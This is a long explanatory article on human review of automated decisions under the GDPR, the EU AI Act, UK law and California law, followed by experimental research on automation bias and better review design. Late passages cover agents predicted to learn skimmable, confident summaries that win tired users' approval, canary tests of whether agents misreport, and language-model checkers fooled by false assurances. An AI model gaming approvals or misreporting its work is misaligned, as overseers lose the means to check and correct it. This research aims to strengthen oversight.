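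In November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed rewriting Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would have given the company with 400 applications a much stronger defence. An early compromise among member governments dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments settled their negotiating position on the wider data protection package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until its members agree their own position. No amendment had passed by October 21, so the original wording of Article 22 still applied.

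### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires providers to design them so that the people who oversee them have five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Article 14: the overseer can | What this might mean for the recruiter |
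|---|---|
| understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | She knows that scores are less reliable for people with unusual careers |
| remain aware of automation bias | Her training and screen remind her that she may rely on the ranking too much |
| interpret the output correctly | She knows whether 83 is a probability, a percentile or neither |
| disregard, override or reverse the output | She can add someone from the 380 |
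| intervene in the system or stop it | She can halt the rejection emails |

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but it only requires enabling people to "remain aware" of it. In the tissue-sample experiments, participants who had read a warning about errors still did worse with the AI than people who worked without it, so awareness alone may not prevent the bias.

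All five items in the table are abilities, so unless the vendor's instructions require more, the recruiter could have every one of them and still approve the shortlist without opening any of the 380 files. The Act also allows a supervisor to watch many decisions and step in occasionally. The test under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, is whether a person took part in the particular decision. A company can therefore satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still make a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

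The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a street camera. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

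The word "separately" matters because separate checking stops one person from copying the other, but both can still be misled by the same resemblance. Suppose the software proposes 100 wrong matches, and each of two checkers alone would wrongly confirm 30 of them. If their errors are independent, about nine wrong matches get past both. If 25 of the faces are such close look-alikes that they fool both checkers, at least 25 get through. Checkers are likely to share errors in this way because face searches pick out look-alikes.

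### Why adding a recruiter doesn't change the category

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor cannot keep its ranking software out of the high-risk category by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice. Classification depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for, and adding a person does not change that purpose. Human involvement therefore has "no effect" on whether a system falls within one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include recruitment.

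The European Commission applies this to a case almost identical to the shortlist, a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who can review, override or supplement its recommendations. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another of the Commission's examples, software checks applicants' backgrounds and labels some applicants "high risk". The process formally includes human review, but recruiters may set those applicants aside before anyone reads their files.

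Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system with a listed use can be exempt from high-risk status if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence them without proper human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Human involvement can help show that a system has one of these limited roles. But the European Commission says that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

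Software that schedules interviews or sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database can qualify for this exemption. The ranking tool can't, because it profiles people, which here means evaluating their personal characteristics by computer. Systems that do this remain high-risk even when their task is preparatory. If a vendor split the tool into one program that extracts skills from CVs and another that ranks the results, regulators would assess the combination as a whole.

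Under the AI Act, vendors therefore have little reason to invent a human reviewer, but they do have a reason to describe their software as "procedural" or "preparatory". According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed ending the requirement that providers who rely on the exemption register their systems in an EU database. Parliament and the member governments refused and agreed to a simpler registration procedure instead, so regulators can still see who has used the exemption.

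The guidelines are not binding and remain a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. But the Act's list of high-risk uses supports the main point, because it describes systems by their purpose and contains no general exception for those with human reviewers.

### Later dates and a missing standard

None of these duties yet applies to the company with the shortlist. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the start of the rules for recruitment and other listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys start on August 2, 2028. The underlying duties did not change, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

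Older systems may stay exempt for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. Cooley adds that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so if the vendor lawfully sells its first copy of the ranking software in November 2027, it can go on selling materially unchanged copies without taking on the new duties. Public authorities' systems have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030, so an existing fraud score at a rent office could run for years before these oversight rules apply to it.

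One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed specifications. Once the EU has officially published such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines, in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

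The vendor therefore has no official specification of what makes a ranking screen good enough. It has to decide whether a line of small print about automation bias is enough, or whether the screen should withhold the ranking until the recruiter has read some applications. The standard may not be ready in time, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when it is finished.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

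The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on February 5, 2026 it replaced Article 22 of its version with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

UK organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate most decisions. Strict conditions remain for significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin. Otherwise, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides four safeguards. It must give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

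The law does not list what makes involvement meaningful. Ministers can use Article 22D to declare that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is also updating its advice. Its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), went out for consultation on March 31 and had not been finalized by mid-2026. The final text will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

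The regulator's earlier guidance on AI suggests what it will look for. That guidance required reviewers to play an active part, weigh and interpret the machine's recommendation, consider the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

The 380 rejections would probably fail this test, because they depend entirely on profiling and the recruiter considered nothing about those applicants. In the UK, though, this doesn't make the rejections unlawful. If the ranking uses no sensitive data and the company has a legal basis for it, the company can admit that software rejected the 380 and offer them the four safeguards.

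### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations contain the most explicit definition of human involvement. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision,
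- review and analyse that output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, and covered businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 1, 2027. If a business makes a significant decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing, without such a reviewer, it must notify people beforehand, let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain on request how it used the technology in their case. One exception to the opt-out covers hiring software that works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

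The recruiter may well pass the first and third parts of the test, but she fails the second for the 380, because she analysed neither their scores nor anything else about them. The rules may still apply if an employer argues that filtering applicants is only a preliminary step. Commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to exempt software that searches applications for keywords, and it refused. *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency's published replies to comments on the draft, says the rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement.

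Some businesses called the test in the definition vague and proposed that a reviewer should only need the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, without reviewing each result. The agency declined to change the wording but confirmed that reviewers need not analyse "all" information. Other critics objected that the definition was narrower than an earlier draft, which had also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. They argued that businesses could keep influential systems outside the narrower definition by adding minimal human involvement, and that businesses had already avoided New York City's law on hiring software in this way.

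These critics also asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources. This reading would rule out a one-click approval of 380 rejections. But it appears in the agency's explanation, not in the three-part test, so a business that reads only the definition would miss it.

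The agency also answered that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage". That is legally correct, but in practice each business makes the first judgment about whether its reviewer is involved enough. If it wrongly decides that the reviewer is, it sends no notice. The rejected applicants then have no particular reason to suspect that software made the decision, and the regulator receives no complaints from them.

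A company that successfully claims human involvement must still follow California's separate civil rights rules on hiring software. These rules, in force since October 2025, also cover tools that only help a person decide, so an employer can be liable for discrimination caused by the ranking software even if a recruiter reviews every file.

### What a company gains by involving a person

The laws differ most in what a company gets in return for a careful review.

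| Law | What the person needs | Effect of enough human involvement | The 380 rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Authority, competence and consideration of the relevant data, according to regulators | Article 22 no longer applies | Probably solely automated, and unlawful without an exception |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and support, plus the five abilities | None on high-risk status | The ranking tool is high-risk in any case |
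| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | The limits and four safeguards no longer apply | Probably solely automated, but lawful with safeguards if no sensitive data is used |
| California privacy regulations | Interpretation, analysis and authority | Notice, opt-out and access rules no longer apply | Probably covered |

The UK company would need about 33 hours to read all 400 applications. If it openly automated the rejections and 5% of the 380 rejected applicants asked for human intervention, handling the 19 requests would take nine and a half hours, at half an hour each. It would spend the least time by having the recruiter click "approve" and calling that meaningful involvement. This would probably break the law, but unless somebody found out, the company would avoid both reading the applications and providing the safeguards.

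Rules of this kind can encourage real review, because a company that wants to avoid sending notices and handling objections has a reason to train its recruiter and give her time to read. But if regulators rarely examine what reviewers do, the company can avoid those duties just as easily with a nominal reviewer.

In the EU, a company that says software alone rejected the 380 may be admitting to an unlawful decision, so it has a strong reason to claim that the recruiter decided. In the UK, it would usually have to provide only the four safeguards. The change gave UK applicants less protection from automation, but it also gave companies less reason to hide their use of it.

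Under the AI Act, adding a nominal reviewer brings no advantage, at least in how a system is classified. The Act also preserves some information for outsiders, because deployers of listed high-risk systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is in use. This duty will apply whether or not the recruiter reads anything, so the 380 will know that a system was used and can follow up. In California, a business does not have to give the corresponding notice if it concludes that its reviewer is involved enough.

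The Act's classification rules give employers no incentive to review applications carefully. A company uses a high-risk system whether its recruiters read all 400 applications or only 20. Within the EU, Article 22 provides that incentive, because only the careful company can avoid it. The two laws are therefore stronger together than either is alone, provided that somebody checks what the recruiters do.

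None of the four laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer, or makes a reviewer's legal status depend on whether she improves the decisions. A recruiter who carefully analyses every file can be "meaningfully involved" even if she makes the shortlist worse.

### Who may deny a medical claim

Some US health insurance rules reserve a particular decision for a person. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An AI tool may not make such a denial, even in part.

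Federal rules are similar for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide publicly funded cover to older and disabled Americans. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review any denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Arizona has gone further since mid-2026, requiring the insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

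These rules concern refusals and leave insurers much freer to automate approvals. They resemble the confirmation rule in the formal models, which makes sense here if denying necessary treatment does more harm than paying for unnecessary treatment. A similar rule for hiring would let software shortlist applicants but require the recruiter to read each of the other 380 files before rejecting anyone.

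Even then, much would depend on what counts as "review". Doctors reportedly signed Cigna's 1.2-second rejections, so a rule that only reserved the decision for a doctor would not have stopped them. California requires more than a signature, because the reviewer must consider the patient's history and circumstances.

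## Tests of human review rules and proposals for better design

Rules that require human review work only if people can do the job the rules give them. Green (2022) concludes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people mostly can't. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government software, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk scores. Crootof and colleagues' count of more than forty policies comes from this collection.

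| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token reviewer is enough to escape the rule, and most high-stakes government software already leaves the final decision to a person |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override software at the wrong times |
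| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government face recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Rules for human review usually call for a reviewer who can overrule the software, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Judges can already overrule risk scores, and they often do so to detain people whom the score would release. Explanations of the software's output can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Police in London judged the matches from a live face recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were.

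A score can also change the decisions of people who don't defer to it. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Those who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it.

This evidence shows that not every reviewer is adequate, but human review can still help. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many of a faulty score's errors, as Green acknowledges, and the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with software than without it. Green calls it an open question how far better design could improve review. His complaint about definitions is also slightly out of date, since California now has its three-part test.

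### How review can excuse a bad tool

Green also argues that having a human reviewer makes faulty software look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score that predicts new arrests, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

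Human review also lets an agency promote software as better than people, then point to the people who check it when critics object. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision but described it as only a "second opinion". After a false face recognition match led to the arrest of an innocent Black man in Detroit, all three companies behind the system blamed the way people had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

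Better reviewers would not answer the objection that a tool expands surveillance. A reviewer who catches every error only makes such a tool harder to oppose.

The examples show officials and companies using human review as a defence, but not how many agencies bought software they would otherwise have rejected. Without that number, the charge doesn't count against review rules in general.

### What else a reviewer is for

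A reviewer who is worse than the software on average may still be right about an unusual case. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment and assumes that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows about the refusal can correct it without being good at predicting risk in general. Green would rather have the designers add the missing factor, or abandon the software if they can't. That works for factors somebody has thought of, but designers can't anticipate every unusual circumstance.

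People may also be owed a reason for a decision. A claimant whose rent money has stopped cannot argue with "Your score was 83." If she is told "Your form lists one adult, but two people receive post at your address," she can explain why her brother's post comes to her. A reviewer who writes that reason might lead the office to correct an error she did not catch herself, because the claimant now knows what to dispute.

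The argument from dignity for human review doesn't depend on how many errors reviewers correct. Many people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and some philosophers hold that justice to an individual requires human judgment wherever a decision involves ethics and context. But this argument doesn't support rubber-stamping, because a claimant whose file nobody read has not been judged by a human.

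Another reason for human review is that people need someone to appeal to. Green objects on practical grounds that a right to ask for human review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the knowledge or means to use it.

Crootof and colleagues sort such purposes into nine roles. The examples in the last column apply them to the rent office.

| Role | What the person is there to do | How the rent office could fail |
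|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, unusual cases and bias | The reviewer confirms wrong flags |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Nobody can halt a faulty run |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | The letter quotes only a score |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Nobody has read the claim |
| Accountability | Carry liability or blame | A junior clerk answers for software she couldn't change |
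| Stand-in | Show that someone has acted, or represent human values | The signature is automatic |
| Friction | Slow the process down | One click suspends 200 claims |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | The office dismisses its caseworkers |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Claimants can't reach anyone |

A review rule can fail at one purpose and still serve another. Suppose an office can't suspend a claimant's payments until a reviewer signs the suspension, which takes two days. If she signs every suspension, she corrects no errors, but claimants still have two days to call before their payments stop.

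Almost any useless reviewer fills at least one of the roles on the list, so an agency that promised accuracy could respond to a bad test result by announcing that its reviewers were really there for dignity. The paper partly anticipates this danger when it calls some of the roles distasteful. To prevent it, a rule would have to name the role before anyone measures the results, and the agency would then have to test its reviewers in that role.

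### Experiments on the rules themselves

Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested what happens when people are allowed to adjust a machine's recommendation. They asked 292 students at a Swiss technical university to predict, from short personal profiles, how others had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers had matched the two so closely that the estimates were almost identical.

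Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than estimates with small errors. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' account of the experiment on Oxford Law Blogs, adds that students who could make adjustments felt more confident in their predictions.

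This is a small-scale version of Green's charge, since the right to intervene made the model more popular without improving the results. The students may have failed to fix large errors because they had only the profile, and a profile that misled the model probably misled them too. This matters for design because a manager who had taught the pupil might have done better.

Wisconsin's rule relies on warnings. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested those warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Plainer language made no real difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

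A stronger version, which added feedback, a financial incentive and striking graphical warnings, did change decisions, but for the worse. Participants followed the advice less, mainly when it was closer to the truth.

Warnings worked better in the tissue-sample experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). People could do that task well unaided, so a warning gave them a reason to use a skill they already had. Hardly anyone can predict from a case summary who will reoffend, and a warning doesn't give people that ability.

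*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers correct discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to pay back. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose between pairs of these people as workers or borrowers, and their pay depended on how well a chosen person had performed. Some decided unaided, while others saw advice from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

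Participants were equally likely to follow the fair and generic systems. Even when a system clearly recommended one candidate, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed whom they chose. Without a system, participants favoured women over men. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one participants discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce the nationality bias. Reviewers can therefore reject a large share of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias.

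Nobody paid these participants to be fair, though, and most would have earned more by following either system every time. The experiment shows what reviewers do when fairness costs them money and is not clearly part of the job. Real reviewers may face similar conditions. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 participants and found that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

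Preparing reviewers may help a little. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that in a University of Washington hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants began with a test of their unconscious associations. Only a longer study could show whether the effect lasts through months of routine hiring.

### Safer choices, weaker responsibility

A designer can also prevent bad decisions by taking options away from the reviewer. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) showed 274 people videos from a delivery drone in ten critical situations. Participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions in each situation. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, greying out unsafe actions but never the right one. In the tenth situation, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one.

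Participants with a single option made better and faster decisions. They also felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to accuracy or felt responsibility.

The accuracy gain is less impressive than it sounds because the one available action was always correct in the first nine situations. A drone that carried it out automatically would never have crashed in them, so the reviewer could only match that record or do worse by rejecting the action. Designers who want accuracy here should leave the reviewer out, unless they want someone to be responsible, in which case they should give her a choice that affects the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn against offering one sensible action and one absurd one so that the reviewer feels she has decided.

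The study measured how responsible participants felt. Those with two to six options felt more responsible for the last crash, although no choice of theirs could have prevented it. An organisation looking for someone to blame would benefit from this effect.

### Approval before use

Green proposes moving the main check to before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would have to justify its plan in writing, including any role for human reviewers. Some uses would be prohibited however well the software worked. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

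| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

The rent office's fraud score would probably fall in the top right. Suspending someone's rent money calls for discretion, and a trustworthy algorithm needs an outcome that the agency can measure properly, which a file marked "fraud confirmed" without an investigation doesn't provide.

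If people and software are to work together, the agency would need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests cheap online experiments with members of the public to find the obvious problems, followed by laboratory tests with the staff who will use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor the system afterwards. An elected body or the public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the software without approval. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its departments to get the city council's consent for surveillance technology through a roughly similar process.

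The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system and would make it harder for them to blame a clerk later. Its weakness is that approvers depend on the information they are given. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that left out income averaging and the lawyers' doubts. Publishing the report would help, because outsiders could notice omissions like these. Short laboratory tests also can't detect habits that reviewers develop over a year, so detecting those depends largely on the later monitoring.

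Green's process could also delay the software, which would harm the public if the software is better than what it would replace. Green offers precedents for the process but no evidence that agencies that follow it end up with better systems.

### Fewer cases for each reviewer

The rent office's five reviewers get 2,000 flagged claims a day, which leaves them 72 seconds for each. If each claim took ten minutes, the office would need 42 reviewers to review them all, and five could review only 240 a day.

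A limit of 240 does not determine what happens to the other 1,760 claims, which matters more than the limit itself. If the software suspends them automatically, most claimants are worse off than before. If the office keeps paying them until someone reviews them, the limit protects honest claimants but lets some fraud continue.

The office also has to pick the 240 cases for review. An obvious method is to pick those in which the software is least certain. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, 70 of them among the 200 least certain cases. A perfect reviewer of those 200 would fix 70 mistakes but never see the 30 among the other 800, where the software was more certain. She would also need a random sample of the 800 to find any of those, and a sample of 80 would turn up only about three. Reviewing only hard cases could also weaken her sense of what an ordinary claim looks like.

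Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, propose the reverse arrangement. The person decides every case, and the system offers advice only when it is likely to help her. This keeps her in practice but saves less labour. To learn where she tends to go wrong, the system also needs records of her past decisions and the right answers.

The radiology studies give some support to both kinds of selection, since sorting mammograms worked well and mixing human and machine judgment on every X-ray did not. The evidence for caseload limits is less direct. Time pressure made the puzzle-solvers less accurate, but extra time doesn't ensure careful review.

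Incentives can cancel out the benefit of extra review time. If approving a flag takes two minutes and overruling it takes twenty, a reviewer judged on the number of cases finished completes nine fewer for each override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats oversight as real only if reviewers with such a target can override without harming their careers.

### Agents that keep asking for permission

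Workload becomes harder to control when the software is an AI agent, which carries out many steps by itself and asks its user to approve some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the user has to do her own work while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, tool calls and long written reasoning faster than she can read them, and after enough requests she stops paying attention to what she approves. They add that long use of such systems weakens the skills needed to supervise them.

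They also describe how this could get worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, a tired user's quick "yes" rewards whatever produced it. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is a prediction, though it resembles how the fraud score learns from its reviewers' clicks.

Mitchell and colleagues propose deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking, so that users see fewer but more important requests. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, while still stopping before any step with serious consequences. Employers could enforce breaks, divide long periods of supervision among several people, and rotate staff between work with and without AI. No one should approve an output they benefit from.

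Each remedy has drawbacks. Whoever draws the boundary has to foresee which actions are dangerous, and a reviewer may approve a batch of forty changes with the same quick click as a single change. Breaks and rotation require more staff, which reduces the savings that made the agent attractive.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow its plan while it runs. This difference is real, but their paper combines argument with a review of earlier research, and they did not test their remedies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is likewise either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Researchers are only beginning to learn how people supervise agents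 in their daily work.

### Planted errors

An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate by adding known errors to the reviewer's queue. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They would test agents similarly, for example by deleting a file, asking an agent to summarise it and checking whether it reports that it can't.

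Random audits turn up few real misses, but an office can plant as many errors as it likes. It needs a fair number to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 planted errors has a measured rate of 80%, but her true rate could easily be anywhere from 63% to 90%. If she catches 240 of 300, the range narrows to about 75% to 84%. If each of five reviewers handles 48 claims a day, including one with a planted error, the office needs 60 working days to collect 300 results for the team and 300 working days to collect that many for each reviewer. Frequent tests are therefore better for judging the review process than for ranking reviewers.

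Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If reviewers caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors about the rules, as in the emissions experiment, an office that planted only typing errors would report a catch rate of 82%. If half its real errors were about the rules and the rest were typing errors, the true rate would be about 57%.

The tests also have to cover both kinds of software mistake. The office has to include wrongly flagged claims to test whether the reviewer follows bad advice, and fraudulent claims with no flag to test whether she notices what the software missed. In either case, the claims must be fictional or the payment system must ignore them, so that no real tenant loses money because of a test.

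Some decisions are hard to test with planted cases because no one knows the right answer. An office can plant a forged payslip, but a court would have to reuse old cases to know what the defendant went on to do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that for an important group of oversight tasks, people disagree about what the unbiased outcome would be, or change their view over time. The paper concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that automation bias has occurred.

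### Information the software lacks

An organisation can also give reviewers evidence that the machine doesn't have, such as the family records available to the Allegheny County workers. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed thought their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation.

The rent office could require a telephone call before any suspension. Of 10,000 claims, its software flags 160 fraudulent and 490 honest ones. If a call cleared up the problem for 70% of the honest claimants, and 10% of the fraudulent ones persuaded staff not to suspend them, the office would suspend 147 honest claimants instead of 490, and 144 fraudulent ones instead of 160. At ten minutes each, the 650 calls would take about 108 hours.

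If the caller has already seen "high risk", she may hear a nervous answer as a guilty one, and her evidence is no longer independent of the score. She could ask a fixed set of questions and record the answers before seeing the score, which is a form of cognitive forcing. That procedure had mixed results in the laboratory, but people there first examined the same recording or picture as the machine, whereas a call provides new information.

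Some of the people taking calls would also judge callers badly. Accent, age and fluency affect how convincing a person sounds, and a telephone call exposes claimants to prejudice that a form might have avoided. Somebody has to check the results across many calls for signs of this bias.

### Patterns that no single case reveals

Suppose a reviewer approves 60 of 100 applications from men and 45 of 100 from women with similar qualifications. Each rejection may look reasonable by itself. The gap appears only when someone adds up the cases, and even then it is barely larger than chance would explain. Each participant in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made 12 choices, too few to tell whether any one person was biased.

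Organisations are therefore better placed than reviewers to find bias. Green wants agencies to monitor overrides for racial disparities. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its study, recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Gaudeul and colleagues want overseers to review overrides as well as the software, because participants in their study used overrides partly to favour candidates they preferred.

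Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching how reviewers work. One warning sign would be review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise with the difficulty of the case. Another would be a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes are high. These signs don't prove that a decision was wrong, since experienced people also get faster, but they are useful for choosing which files a second person should read.

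Such monitoring is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the data to discipline staff. Reviewers can also game it. If they know that the system flags approvals made in under a minute, they can open the file and wait before approving it. Checking for discrimination also requires the organisation to record the gender or ethnic origin of the people it decides about, which many would rather it didn't know.

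### A second model as checker

If human reviewers can't keep up, a second AI model could check the first model's work. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and it can read every case. But a checking model often relies on reports from other software, so it may have its own version of automation bias.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured this with language models that looked for security flaws in computer code. The models examined functions (short pieces of a program), some with a real flaw and some in which a programmer had repaired the flaw. Each function came with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). Reading the code was enough to disprove every false claim.

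One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms did no such harm, as the model correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions with them, compared with 67% with true notes. A false alarm apparently led the model to search for the supposedly missing check, which it found in place, while an assurance gave it no reason to search.

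Seven newer models showed the same pattern on average. False assurances moved their verdicts towards the false claim by 16 percentage points more than false alarms did. The size of the effect varied, and some models that flagged nearly everything were hard to mislead in either direction. People similarly tend to miss problems when no warning appears. A checker at the rent office might investigate "income mismatch" but accept "identity verified" without checking it.

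Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably work, and the most promising instruction failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. They got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then showing it which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

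The separate step requires more computing for every note, but this costs little compared with a reviewer's time. It also requires something to check the note against. All the code was available for that purpose, but in the rent office, the record that would confirm "identity verified" may be in another agency's database or may not exist. A second model that reads the same file as the first will tend to miss the same things.
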